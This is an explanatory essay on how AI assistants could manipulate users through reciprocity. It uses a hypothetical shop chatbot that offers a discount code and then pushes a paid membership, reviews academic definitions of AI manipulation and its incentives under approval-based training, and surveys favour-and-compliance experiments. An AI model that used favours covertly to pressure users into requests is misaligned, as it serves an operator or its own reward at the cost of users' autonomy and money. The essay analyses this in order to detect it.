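# Reciprocity as a Means of Manipulation by AI Systems, and How to Detect It

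## Reciprocity, and when using it is manipulation

The norm of reciprocity is the social rule that people should help those who have helped them. Much ordinary cooperation depends on it, but people can also use it to get what they want by doing someone a favour before making a request. Goei (2003), in *The Path from Favors to Compliance*, noted that several studies had suggested this works better than asking directly. A favour here means anything of value that a person receives before a request, including information, effort, a discount or a personal disclosure. AI assistants routinely do such favours, and many are deployed by businesses that want something from the user.

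Suppose a user asks the AI assistant on a shop's website for walking boots. The assistant finds a pair and, without being asked, also offers a discount code worth £8. The user thanks it, and in its next message the assistant asks for the user's phone number and suggests joining the shop's members' club for £6 a month. This is a favour-then-request sequence, in which one party does a favour and then makes a request. The term covers only what an observer can see in the conversation, so it applies whether or not there was any manipulation. Reciprocity pressure is narrower and means doing someone a favour in order to make them feel obliged to grant a later request.

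In a version with a different ending, the assistant gives the same code, then asks for a phone number because the courier needs one to arrange delivery, and says that the code works either way. Few people would object to this version, although the sequence is the same.

### What the norm demands

In "The Norm of Reciprocity" (1960; Spanish translation, *La norma de reciprocidad*), the sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed that the norm requires, at a minimum, that people in every society help those who have helped them and not injure them. He offered its universality as a hypothesis, and suspected that the norm was as important an element of culture as the incest taboo. He also distinguished the debts it creates, which arise from what one party has already done for the other, from the duties that go with a role, such as a nurse's duty to care for her patients.

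That distinction matters for software whose role is to help. If finding discounts is part of the assistant's job, the user has received a service and owes nothing more for it. But the user didn't ask for the discount code, so it may feel more like a present. *Reactions To Receiving Expected And Unexpected Help* (1977) tested a similar idea in an experiment with sixty white South African high-school students. The researchers predicted that people would give more in return for unexpected help than for expected help.

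According to Gouldner, the size of the debt depends on, among other things, how badly the recipient needed the help, what the giver could afford, the giver's motives, and whether the giver acted freely. By these criteria, a friend who lends her last £20 to someone stranded at a station creates a large debt. The shopping assistant creates a small one, because the user could have managed without £8 off, the software gave up nothing by providing the code, the purpose of the offer was to make a sale, and the assistant did what the shop had set it up to do. A user who reasoned this way would feel very little debt, but the user sees a code and a friendly message and could easily overrate the favour.

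Gouldner left it as an empirical question whether the norm requires a return of equal value. His example of a strong form of the norm comes from the Philippines, where a man whose *compadre* pays his doctor's bill in a time of need has to help the *compadre*'s eldest son get a government job. The two favours differ in kind, so their values can't be compared exactly. This helps a giver who gives little and asks for much. If the user joins the members' club and forgets about it for a year, they will have paid £72 in return for a favour worth £8.

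### Four reasons to say yes

Compliance means doing what another party asks, regardless of what one believes about it. A user who has just received a discount code might comply with a request for at least four reasons, and the norm of reciprocity explains only some of them.

The user may feel obligation, a sense of debt that returning the favour would relieve, or gratitude, which is more pleasant. *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, a replication of a 2006 experiment, describes gratitude as a positive emotion that comes from appreciating what another person has done. It may depend on how much the helper gave up, how valuable the help was and whether the helper meant well. Early researchers often equated the two feelings, but they diverge when the helper seems to want something. *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness*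 reports that altruistic favours foster gratitude, while strategic favours can burden recipients, who may feel indebted and driven to return them. A discount code followed immediately by a sales request looks strategic, so a user who notices should feel more debt than gratitude, if they feel anything.

A third possibility is liking, where the user wants to please an assistant that has been nice. In *The Mediating Roles of Liking and Obligation*, Goei, Lindsey and colleagues (2003) modelled liking and obligation as independent ways a favour can lead to compliance, and tested the model on 73 female undergraduates. Dennis Regan had also tried to separate the two in a 1971 experiment.

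The code may also build trust, which *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) describes as a willingness to depend on another party despite possible bad consequences. A code that works is some evidence that the assistant knows the shop's prices and will save the user money. The user may then trust the assistant's opinion of the members' club as well.

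Different things affect the four reasons. Telling the user "you owe us nothing for the code" ought to weaken obligation without affecting trust. Telling the user that the shop has instructed the assistant to sell memberships ought to reduce trust, and probably gratitude, but might not remove a sense of debt. Someone who joins the club out of trust is not reciprocating, even though the transcript looks the same. The studies behind these distinctions examined favours between people, so they do not show whether people have any of the four feelings towards software.

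### Who stands to gain

How we judge the shop assistant's second message depends on whose interest it serves, and an AI system's message could serve several parties. Developers first train a language model to imitate large amounts of human text, some of which contains manipulation. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers, the developer fits a reward function to those judgements, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. The operator, the business that deploys the model in a product, adds a system prompt containing instructions that the user normally does not see. In the example, the operator is the shop, and its system prompt might tell the assistant to sign up members.

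The shop gains most obviously, by collecting fees and phone numbers. The developer may gain if satisfied users and operators keep coming back. The third candidate is the model itself. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that training on approval gives a model an incentive to win approval by any available means, including manipulative ones. A model could learn to give small presents before making requests because raters liked such conversations, even if neither the shop nor the developer wanted it to.

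### Tests for manipulation

A useful assistant helps people and often has to ask them for things, such as a missing detail, a file, or permission to place an order. Almost any long conversation with one therefore contains a favour followed by a request, and a rule against that sequence would prohibit ordinary assistance. Whatever is wrong with the members' club request must be something other than the order of events, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what it is.

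According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised March 2026), most philosophical accounts fall roughly into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. The entry opens with ten tactics one person might use on another, including charm, guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail. The dataset ChatbotManip uses such tactics as labels for chatbot conversations. Doing someone a favour is not among the entry's ten. The closest are charm and guilt trips, since a favour can be used to charm someone or to make them feel guilty.

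Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, developed a version of the trickery account. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short when it is false, an emotion when it does not suit the situation, and attention when it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice. In the shop example, the question is whether a feeling of debt suits the situation, and Gouldner's conditions help answer it. A strong feeling of debt suits a costly favour that was freely given, but not a code that the shop hands to every visitor. If the assistant also implies that it went to special trouble, it adds a false belief to the unsuitable emotion. The request also draws attention away from the relevant question of whether the club is worth £6 a month. In the courier version, the user's beliefs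 are true and the user has a good reason to give the number.

Pressure is a problem for this account, since a user may see everything clearly and still find it awkward to refuse. Noggle's more recent answer, the "Mistake Account" of 2025, is that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake, and that under pressure the mistake is akratic choice, or acting against one's own better judgement. This fits a user who thinks the club is a waste of money and joins anyway, but it fits poorly when a user decides that £6 is a fair price for ending an embarrassing conversation, because that choice may be sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also leaves open whether the claim about akrasia will convince.

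These accounts were developed for human manipulators, who have intentions. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines manipulation by language models without requiring intent. Under its definition, a model's communication is manipulative if the human responds to it in a way that benefits the model, for at least one of three reasons: something bypassed their rational deliberation, they adopted a faulty mental state, or they were under pressure because the model would make them worse off if they didn't do as it said. A response benefits the model if it serves the objective used in training, such as by earning a higher reward, or a goal inferred from how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. The benefit condition is meant to distinguish systematic manipulation from random error.

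Whether the shopping example meets this definition depends on two facts that a transcript does not contain. The first is the user's state of mind. Misplaced indebtedness would count as a faulty mental state, whereas the pressure clause applies only if the assistant itself imposes a cost, for example by hinting that the code will expire unless the user joins. The second is whether a sign-up benefits the model. It does if training rewarded sales or the approval that such conversations receive. If the model is merely following the shop's system prompt, the gain may be entirely the shop's, and the definition fits poorly. This is a gap for commercial assistants, though an understandable one, because Kenton and colleagues were writing about accidental design faults and set aside malicious use by humans. The courier version meets the definition easily. Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition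 is broad enough to include jokes and sad stories, but they would rather identify too many cases than too few.

An example from the philosopher Kate Manne, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that a favour can manipulate even when nobody means it to. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. The gifts make them feel guilty, which seems manipulative, but Joan has no conscious intention of making anyone feel guilty. Those who think manipulation requires intention can reply that Joan isn't manipulating anyone. For AI systems, the encyclopedia lists several possible replies, including that they manipulate only in a looser sense and that the fault lies with designers who took too little care.

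Carroll and colleagues keep intent but redefine it. They describe manipulation along four axes, and the shopping example looks different on each.

A system has an incentive to influence a human if doing so raises the reward it receives in training, though it may not act on that incentive. In a diagram of the incentive, a path must run from the system's actions to its reward through the human's behaviour. An assistant rewarded for sign-ups has this incentive, but one rewarded only for correct answers about boots may not.

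They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One proposed test is to change the consequences of the behaviour and see whether the behaviour adapts. For the shop, that would mean comparing a version of the assistant for which membership sales count with one for which they don't. If both versions offer the code, it is probably just service. If only the first does, the assistant is using the favour to support the request. This gives a usable reading of "in order to" in the definition of reciprocity pressure without settling what a language model wants.

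Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, because they class influence a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Here the code and the request are in plain view, but the instruction to sell memberships is hidden. A blunter assistant might write, "I found you a code, so how about joining?" Nothing about that is covert, yet it presses on the person's sense of debt harder than the original did. Guilt trips and nagging are also open, and most people call them manipulative. Covertness therefore seems to be a useful warning sign of manipulation through reciprocity, but a poor requirement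 for it.

Finally, whether the assistant harms a user depends on what would have happened otherwise. The forgetful user is £64 worse off after a year than if the assistant had never mentioned either the code or the club. A user who shops there every week might come out ahead. People can disagree about whether the baseline should be no code, no assistant or a visit to a competitor, and the authors warn that such choices contain hidden value judgements.

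El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm, which helps explain the case of the user who comes out ahead. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up doing or believing. Process harm comes from being influenced in a way that damages their autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. The paper calls an AI output manipulative if it is likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. On this view, manipulation always does process harm, but honest persuasion can still do outcome harm. The courier version does neither. Someone who joins the club out of a misplaced sense of debt and turns out to love it has suffered only process harm. Someone who joins after a fair comparison of costs, then loses their job and cannot pay, has suffered only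 outcome harm.

Process harm is the more practical of the two for judging a single conversation, since nobody in the conversation can know whether the user will forget the subscription. But the definition attributes the user's response to a bias or heuristic without justification, and a person who returns a favour may have no bias at all.

### The case for returning favours

Returning favours is usually sensible. Gouldner argued that the habit makes self-interest support social stability, because anyone who wants help has a reason to give it, and people who might otherwise only press their own claims attend to each other's. Some philosophers go further and defend manipulation itself. Sarah Buss, in arguments summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and is often benign and even valuable, as in courtship.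 Shlomo Cohen counts many everyday kindnesses that smooth over awkwardness as manipulation, and denies that manipulation is typically bad.

On this view, the members' club request needs no special defence. The shop gave up £8 of revenue and would like some loyalty in return, as shops always have. Adults know this and allow for it. Some evidence that they do comes from the workplace. In studies described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), participants felt less obliged to return workplace favours than personal ones, partly because they doubted that the giver was sincere.

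However, people can discount a favour for its motive only if they suspect the motive, and a system prompt hides the shop's motive from them. An assistant that presents itself as the user's helper also invites less suspicion than a salesman on commission. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two parties. A sales pitch is within the terms between a shop and its customer, but much less clearly within those between a person and an adviser who claims to be on their side.

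The benign view also assumes that people are glad to give back, which economists have begun to doubt. Malmendier (2020), in *Rethinking Reciprocity*, calls for a new analysis of why people return kindness, citing experiments on simpler one-sided giving in which seemingly altruistic people were often reluctant to share and avoided situations where they would have to. If people sometimes return favours with the same reluctance, a user may return one and still wish the assistant had never offered the code. The benign view is most plausible when the favour is real, the return is proportionate and refusing is easy. In the original shopping example, it is doubtful that the return is proportionate and unclear whether refusing is easy.

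### What the rules cover

In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues reported that AI companies' content and user policies mostly targeted harmful results, such as output that might encourage self-harm, and gave less attention to the process of persuasion. A policy of that type would not cover a polite request to join a members' club, because the request contains no forbidden content.

European law has addressed the process directly, but with a high threshold. In the wording proposed in 2023, before the final Act, the ban on manipulative AI in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covered systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if three conditions were all met. The technique had to have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It had to lead them to a decision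 they would not otherwise have taken. That decision had to cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes to interpret it through incentive, intent and covertness, defined much as Carroll and colleagues define them, so that a systematic pattern of behaviour could count as purposeful without any human-like reasoning behind it. On that reading, a shopping assistant that produces discount codes only when it has something to sell might well be using a purposefully manipulative technique. It would still probably fall outside the ban as drafted, because giving up a phone number and £6 a month is hard to describe as significant harm to one customer. The proposed wording leaves unclear whether the same small loss, repeated across a million customers, would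 amount to significant harm to a group.

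## Why a small favour raises compliance: the experiments

The best-known evidence that a small favour makes people more compliant comes from an experiment that the psychologist Dennis Regan published in 1971. Its participants were 81 men at Stanford University, and the favour was a bottle of Coke. Later researchers found the same basic result with other students and other favours, though the effect was smaller in the larger studies. Researchers disagree about why it happens. All of these experiments tested favours between people, and none involved a computer.

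### The Coke and the raffle tickets

Propaganda for Change's *Cheers to that. The Reciprocity effect in action* (2015), part of a student project at the University of Warwick, describes Regan's procedure. Before the session, each participant waited with a confederate, a man who posed as another participant but was acting on the experimenter's instructions. A phone rang on the secretary's desk and the confederate answered it. He either explained politely that the secretary was away and that the caller should try again later, to make himself likeable, or was hostile to the caller, to make himself unlikeable.

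The two men then sat apart in another room and rated paintings. During a break the confederate went out. For some participants he came back with two Cokes, saying that the experimenter had let him get one and that he had brought one for the participant too. For others he came back with nothing. In a third group, the experimenter gave both men a Coke. The confederate then asked the participant in a note to buy raffle tickets towards a new gym for his old high school. Afterwards both men filled in a questionnaire, on which the participant reported how much he liked the confederate.

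Participants who had received a Coke from the confederate bought 1.73 tickets on average. Those who had received one from the experimenter bought 1.08, and those who had received nothing bought 0.92.

The experimenter's Coke tests whether a free drink raises sales by putting people in a better, more generous mood, because it is the same drink from someone who isn't selling tickets. It raised sales by only 0.16 tickets, compared with 0.81 for the confederate's Coke, so most of the effect depended on who provided the drink.

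Liking is harder to rule out as an explanation, because bringing someone a drink makes you more likeable. Regan therefore varied the confederate's likeability separately, through the phone call, and measured how much participants liked him. If the Coke worked only by making the confederate more likeable, participants' liking for him should account for the extra sales. The pleasant confederate did sell more tickets in all three groups, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Rhoads and Cialdini report in *The Business of Influence* that participants who liked the confederate more bought more tickets only when he had given them nothing. Among those who had received his Coke, liking made no difference, which suggested that they bought tickets because they felt obliged.

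Goei considered Regan's study the soundest on how the reciprocity norm works, but doubted its conclusion. Regan measured liking but not obligation. He inferred obligation by ruling out liking, which left gratitude as another possible explanation. Having the experimenter give some participants a Coke controlled for the pleasure of having a drink, but it could not separate feeling grateful to the confederate from feeling indebted to him.

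### Gratitude or obligation

Goei tried to measure both gratitude and obligation, first in a pretest with 96 students. A confederate brought the participant a soft drink and, when thanked, replied "You're welcome", "Yep, you owe me one", or that it was nothing and the participant needn't pay it back. Recipients who then completed a questionnaire averaged 6.62 out of 7 for gratitude but only 4.09 for obligation.

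The reassurance seems to have increased people's sense of obligation. Average obligation was 3.27 after the plain "You're welcome", 4.36 after the participant was told not to worry about repaying, and 4.65 after "you owe me one". Goei had not predicted this pattern, and it did not appear when a second confederate casually asked other participants in the hallway whether they felt they owed anything. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that a shopping assistant could remove a sense of debt by adding "you owe us nothing for the code", because mentioning repayment at all may make people think about it.

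The main experiment, with 160 students at Michigan State University, added a measure of compliance. Participants found that they needed an exam booklet they didn't have. The confederate either took a spare from a backpack or ran to a car about 200 yards away and came back out of breath. In the control groups, the researcher supplied the booklets. As they left, the confederate asked the participant to buy $1 raffle tickets for an old high school. Participants who had received the favour agreed to buy 1.25 tickets on average, compared with 0.68 for the controls.

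Recipients who felt more grateful agreed to buy more tickets, with a correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between feeling obliged and agreeing to buy tickets was only 0.02. Goei had tried to encourage a sense of obligation by telling half the participants that they would work with the confederate again, but neither that prospect nor the run to the car made people feel more obliged.

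This is weaker support for gratitude than it looks. People who report more gratitude may be more generous even when no one has done them a favour. Goei also asked the favour groups, but not the controls, to fill in a questionnaire about the favour shortly before the raffle request, so the reminder may have produced some of the extra sales. Goei also excluded two participants who insisted on repaying the confederate before the request, and who were presumably among those who felt most indebted.

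A later set of experiments at a large Midwestern university tried to change feelings of liking and obligation directly. In *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance* (Shaw, 2008), a confederate walked each student to a room that had supposedly moved, then asked for help shelving books. Every student received this favour, so the results concern only what strengthens or weakens its effect. In the first experiment, with 60 students, the confederate bumped into someone on arrival. Later, 75% of students came back to help if the confederate had apologised, 50% if the confederate had sworn at the person, and 40% if the confederate had said nothing. In the second experiment, also with 60 students, 70% complied after a remark intended to raise their sense of obligation, and 70% after one intended to lower it, compared with 45% after no remark. None of the differences in the second experiment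 was statistically significant.

The third experiment combined the two approaches with 44 students. When the confederate was rude and also complained about how much work the favour took, none of eleven students came back. When the confederate was polite and made the same complaint, six of eleven did. Shaw concluded that no amount of obligation makes people comply with someone they dislike, which contradicts the usual reading of Regan. But groups of eleven are too small to settle the question, and the thesis also reports that when the messages came in a different order, five of eleven students helped the rude, complaining confederate.

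Whether gratitude or obligation matters more may also depend on what the giver wants. *Giving without asking*, a Shanghai University of Finance and Economics newsletter article about research on shop gifts, reports that gratitude drives both loyalty and spending, while obligation is the main driver of immediate spending. A researcher who asked users only whether they felt indebted to an AI system could therefore miss much of a favour's effect.

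### When the giver won't find out

People might return a favour to look decent, in which case the effect should vanish when nobody is watching. Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) tested this with 166 undergraduates in *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*. Some participants received a small favour, and all then received a request. Participants in the public half of the design expected the person who had done the favour to learn whether they had complied, while those in the private half did not.

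The favour raised compliance both in public and in private, so concern for appearances can't be the whole explanation. Compliance was higher in public, which suggests that appearances matter too. According to Cialdini and Goldstein's review *Social Influence* (2004), Whatley and colleagues thought that people comply in public to avoid shame and fear, and in private to avoid guilt and pity.

### How quickly the effect fades

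In the laboratory, the request usually comes within minutes of the favour. *Field study of charitable giving reveals that reciprocity decays over time* (Chuan, Kessler and Milkman, 2018) examined longer delays, using more than 18,000 donation requests that a hospital system posted to former patients within four months of their first visit. An extra 30 days between the visit and the letter made a donation less likely.

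The sample is far larger than any in the laboratory studies, but medical care is very different from a free Coke. Hospitals exist to provide it, and over a month a patient's health and memories change along with any sense of debt. The study is good evidence that early requests work better, but it cannot show how quickly the effect of a small favour between strangers fades.

### Favours that look like tactics

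*Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) opens with a story about the Polish psychologist Dariusz Dolinski parking his car in Wrocław. A man waved him into a free space and then offered him a deal on air fresheners. Dolinski bought one, partly because the man had helped him. Moments later a boy offered to wash the car. Dolinski refused, partly because the water was dirty and partly because he felt a bit "had" by the first man, whose tactic he had noticed too late to resist.

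Researchers design compliance experiments to avoid arousing suspicion, and Goei excluded five participants who had become suspicious of the confederate. The published effects were therefore measured mostly in people who saw no ulterior motive in the favour, and they provide little evidence about people who notice the manipulation in time.

The nearest thing to a test is a 2001 experiment by Franklin Boster and colleagues, which Shaw summarises. Participants were asked to keep quiet about a confederate who was cheating in an exam, and those who had received a favour felt no obligation to agree. Boster and colleagues suggested that the improper request either cancelled the obligation or led participants to reinterpret the favour as a bribe. If the second explanation is right, a request can change how people see a favour they have already accepted. That explanation fits the finding that favours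 with a strategic motive produce less gratitude, although those studies measured feelings and this experiment involved a request that many people would refuse anyway.

### Large favours and unwanted ones

A larger favour may not produce more compliance. In Goei's experiment, the run to the car made participants more grateful than the booklet from the backpack did, but it sold no more tickets. Goei didn't check whether participants thought the run took more effort, and the two favours differed only modestly. But SUFE also reports that shop gifts worth as little as $0.50 worked nearly as well as much more expensive ones. Favours that use almost none of an AI system's resources could be enough to raise compliance, if people respond to software in the same way.

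Regan's experiment does not show that people feel obliged even by favours they did not want, a common claim that Propaganda for Change repeats. His participants hadn't asked for a Coke, but he did not compare men who wanted one with men who did not. Unwanted favours might still work. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss, whom Rhoads and Cialdini cite, argued that societies oblige people to accept gifts as well as to repay them, which makes refusing awkward.

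### How strong the evidence is

Goei compared four experiments on favours between strangers by calculating the correlation between receiving a favour and complying in each. The intervals show the range of correlations reasonably compatible with each result.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Favour | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boster and colleagues (1995) | 32 | Soft drink | 0.46 (0.18 to 0.73) |
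| Regan (1971) | 77 | Soft drink | 0.43 (0.24 to 0.60) |
| Whatley and colleagues (1999) | 150 | Soft drink | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.34) |
| Goei (2003) | 153 | Exam booklet | 0.24 (0.09 to 0.39) |

All four studies found that a favour raised compliance, but the effect in the two larger studies was about half that in the two smaller ones. Goei thought this might be due to chance, or to the difference between a written request and one made face to face. Whatley and colleagues used a soft drink and a written request, as Regan had, but still found a small effect, which fits badly with the second explanation. Journals' preference for striking results could also produce this pattern, though four studies are too few to tell. The larger studies' estimates are safer to rely on. A correlation of 0.2 means that the favour accounts for about 4% of the variation in compliance. An effect of that size is easy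 to miss in one conversation but could matter to a business that holds millions of them.

Few formal replications of these experiments are on record. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, a page in an online atlas of replications, covers 64 studies but not Regan's. It lists one successful replication of the 1975 door-in-the-face experiment, in which a requester retreats from a large request to a smaller one. In 2008, Shaw was still calling for a meta-analysis of favours and compliance. Rhoads and Cialdini cite a meta-analysis on a related question. It found that enclosing money with a postal survey raised the return rate by 19 percentage points on average, while promising similar sums on completion had no effect.

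Some textbook claims go well beyond this evidence. Rhoads and Cialdini write that the Coke brought Regan's confederate an average return of 500%. But men who had received nothing still bought 0.92 tickets on average, so the Coke accounts for less than half of the 1.73 tickets bought by those who received one. The money was also meant for a school gym, not for the man who had brought the drink. Participants could not choose to give back exactly what the favour was worth, because the seller set the ticket price. Goei's participants faced the same restriction, and they only had to promise to pay. The idea that people return more than they received therefore rests on very few experiments that were poorly suited to testing it.

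The claim that the reciprocity norm works equally well when people dislike the giver depends heavily on Regan's experiment on 81 men. Shaw's results partly support it and partly contradict it.

Most of the participants were also American students. Rhoads and Cialdini describe a survey that asked Citibank employees in four countries what made them feel obliged to help a colleague. Americans considered whether they owed the colleague a favour, while Germans considered the official rules. Chinese employees considered the colleague's ties to their own group, especially to its senior members, and Spanish employees considered the colleague's ties to their friends. The same favour from an AI product might therefore have different effects on users in different countries.

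### What to look for in a conversation

The experiments suggest that a favour is most likely to raise compliance under the following conditions, most of which an observer could check in a transcript.

- The same party does the favour and makes the request. Regan's experimenter gave out the same Coke, and it did little for the confederate's sales.
- The request comes soon afterwards. An observer can count the messages or minutes in between. Delays of weeks reduce the effect, but the evidence does not identify a cut-off within a conversation.
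- The giver will learn whether the recipient complies. This is nearly always true of a request that the user answers in the chat, but not of a suggestion to buy something elsewhere.
- The request seems proper. Participants bought raffle tickets for schools and helped to shelve books, but a favour did not make them feel obliged to cover up cheating.
- The recipient takes the favour at face value. Thanks are a weak sign of this, and a reply such as "what's the catch?" is a strong sign of the opposite.

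A favour can raise compliance even when it is inexpensive and the giver never mentions a debt. Most of these experiments used favours of this kind, which an observer would miss by searching only for lavish offers or phrases like "you owe me".

The shopping assistant meets the first three conditions when it finds a discount code and then suggests the members' club. It may not meet the fourth, because a paid membership is neither a good cause nor a cover-up. Whether the user takes the code at face value depends partly on the system prompt, which the user cannot see.

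## Gifts in selling, medicine, fundraising and propaganda

Shops, charities, drug companies and political parties give people small presents before asking them for something. Rhoads and Cialdini see the survival of such practices as evidence that they work, because salespeople and fundraisers must drop methods that fail or go out of business. Dolinski is more cautious, and gives the example of a shoe salesman who pretends he can't find the customer's size, then comes back a few minutes later with the last pair. The customer might have bought the shoes just as readily if the salesman had brought them straight away, and only an experiment could show whether the delay made a difference.

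A few field experiments have compared people who received a gift with people who did not, but in medicine and politics researchers mostly have to use records and surveys. None of this evidence involves AI.

### Shops and restaurants

Rhoads and Cialdini list free gifts for listening to a sales pitch, free workouts at health clubs and free home inspections. Tupperware parties, at which guests buy kitchen containers in someone's home, normally begin with games with small Tupperware items as prizes. Guests who win nothing take an item from a grab bag, so everyone receives something before the buying starts. These examples show only that businesses use gifts. A free sample or workout also lets customers try the product, so they may buy it because they liked it.

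A sweet that arrives with a restaurant bill has no such advantage, since the customer has already eaten the meal. Strohmetz, Rind and colleagues (2002) tested this gift in two experiments in *Sweetening the Till*. The figures here come from Changing Minds' *Give Them Candy*, a web page on tipping techniques. In the first experiment, customers who received a piece of chocolate tipped 18% on average, compared with 15% for those who received none. In the second, at a different restaurant, the average tip was 18.95% with no sweet, 19.59% with one and 21.62% with two. On a $50 bill at the second restaurant, two sweets brought in an extra $1.34, but one brought in only 32 cents, much less than a single chocolate would have added at the first.

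How the server offered the sweets also affected the tip. Strohmetz and colleagues thought reciprocity explained their results better than good mood did, though two sweets and a friendlier manner could also improve a customer's mood.

### Charities and surveys

According to Rhoads and Cialdini, the charity Disabled American Veterans raised the response rate to its appeals from 18% to 35% by enclosing personalised address labels worth a few cents. These figures come from the charity's own records, and the mailings may have differed in other ways.

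*Charitable Giving as a Gift Exchange* (Falk, 2004) reports a randomised test with an international children's charity. In December 2001 the charity sent 9,846 letters, mostly to households in and around Zurich, asking for money for schools for street children in Dhaka. A third of the letters contained no gift, a third contained one postcard of a child's painting with an envelope, and a third contained four postcards with four envelopes. A line at the end of the letter described the cards as a gift from the children that the reader could keep or give away.

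Of the people who received no card, 12% donated, compared with 14% of those who received one and 21% of those who received four. *Gift Exchange in the Field* (2007), the published version of the study, gives the increases over no card as 17% and 75%. Those figures appear to come from the rounded percentages, as the raw counts give 18% and 70%. An increase of 70% or 75% is large for a set of cards that cost about half a Swiss franc. Excluding donations above 500 francs, the charity raised 12.21 francs per letter with four cards and 7.56 francs with none.

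The cards may have worked partly by drawing attention to the letter. Falk accepted that this could explain the effect of a single card, but doubted that four cards would attract much more attention than one. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since four cards also make a thicker envelope. The extra donations tended to be slightly smaller than the others, which fits the idea that some people gave just enough to feel they had repaid the gift.

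Falk also checked whether the cards had merely brought donations forward. When the charity wrote to the same people in February 2002, 9.6% of those who had received no card at Christmas gave money, compared with 8.9% of those who had received one and 8.6% of those who had received four. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, they would cancel a third of the gain from the single card, because the one-card group gave 2,433 francs more than the no-card group at Christmas but 817 francs less in February. For the four-card group, the February shortfall was only about 5% of the Christmas gain.

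Falk warned that an unsuitable gift might work less well or even put donors off, and that people who come to expect gifts might stop feeling obliged to repay them. The people in this experiment were on a list with a relatively high response rate, so strangers might react differently.

Money enclosed with a survey can work better than a much larger sum promised for completing it. In a 1992 study cited by Rhoads and Cialdini, 52% of people completed a postal survey that came with a $5 cheque. Only 23% responded when promised $50 on completion, compared with 21% when offered nothing. Most of those who received the cheque but ignored the survey never cashed it. People seem to have treated the $50 as a wage they were free to turn down, and to have felt that keeping the $5 without doing the survey was wrong.

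### Drug companies and doctors

Gifts to doctors in the United States are unusually well documented because federal law makes drug and device companies report them. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) matched the public register of payments for 2013 with prescribing records from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Of 725,169 prescribers, 47% had received something. The mean was $1,750 but the median was $138, because a minority received very large sums. Between 2015 and 2017, 67% of all US physicians received payments, according to *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (I.M. Matters, 2020).

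Most of these payments are meals. In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues examined 279,669 physicians and 63,524 payments connected with four brand-name drugs. Meals made up 95% of the payments, and their average value was less than $20. The researchers compared how often physicians chose the promoted drug over others in its class, adjusting for specialty, practice setting and the number of prescriptions each physician wrote.

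| Promoted drug | Type of drug | Share of prescriptions for that type | Odds ratio for physicians who received one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | Statins | 8.8% | 1.18 |
| Nebivolol | Beta-blockers | 3.3% | 1.70 |
| Olmesartan | ACE inhibitors and ARBs | 1.6% | 1.52 |
| Desvenlafaxine | Antidepressants (SSRIs and SNRIs) | 0.6% | 2.18 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 1.70 is roughly the difference between choosing nebivolol for 3.3% of prescriptions and for 5.5%. Physicians who received more meals, or meals costing more than $20, prescribed the promoted drugs at even higher rates.

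DeJong and colleagues describe this as an association rather than cause and effect, for good reason. Sales representatives may prefer to take out doctors who already like the drug. The payment data also covered only August to December 2013, while the prescribing data covered the whole year, so many of the prescriptions came before the recorded meals. Even if the lunches did change what doctors prescribed, reciprocity may not have been the cause. The representative would usually have talked about the drug during the meal, and the doctor may have been persuaded by the information or have hoped for more invitations.

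Later reviews found the same association. *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) covered 36 studies containing 101 analyses, of which 89 linked payments to more prescribing, higher costs or more use of branded drugs. All 25 studies that tested for a dose-response relationship, in which larger or more frequent payments go with more prescribing, found one. All nine that checked whether the timing of payments and prescribing fitted found that it did. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the payments probably do affect prescribing, though 21 of the 36 studies had a serious risk of bias.

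The dose-response evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the same pattern would appear if companies spent most on the doctors who already prescribed their drugs most. The evidence on timing and on rules that restrict marketing is harder to explain this way. Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, reviewed ten US studies of painkillers. All 38 comparisons involving payments or other contact with companies pointed towards more prescribing or spending, and all six involving restrictions pointed towards less. However, the review lists unmeasured differences between doctors as a key concern.

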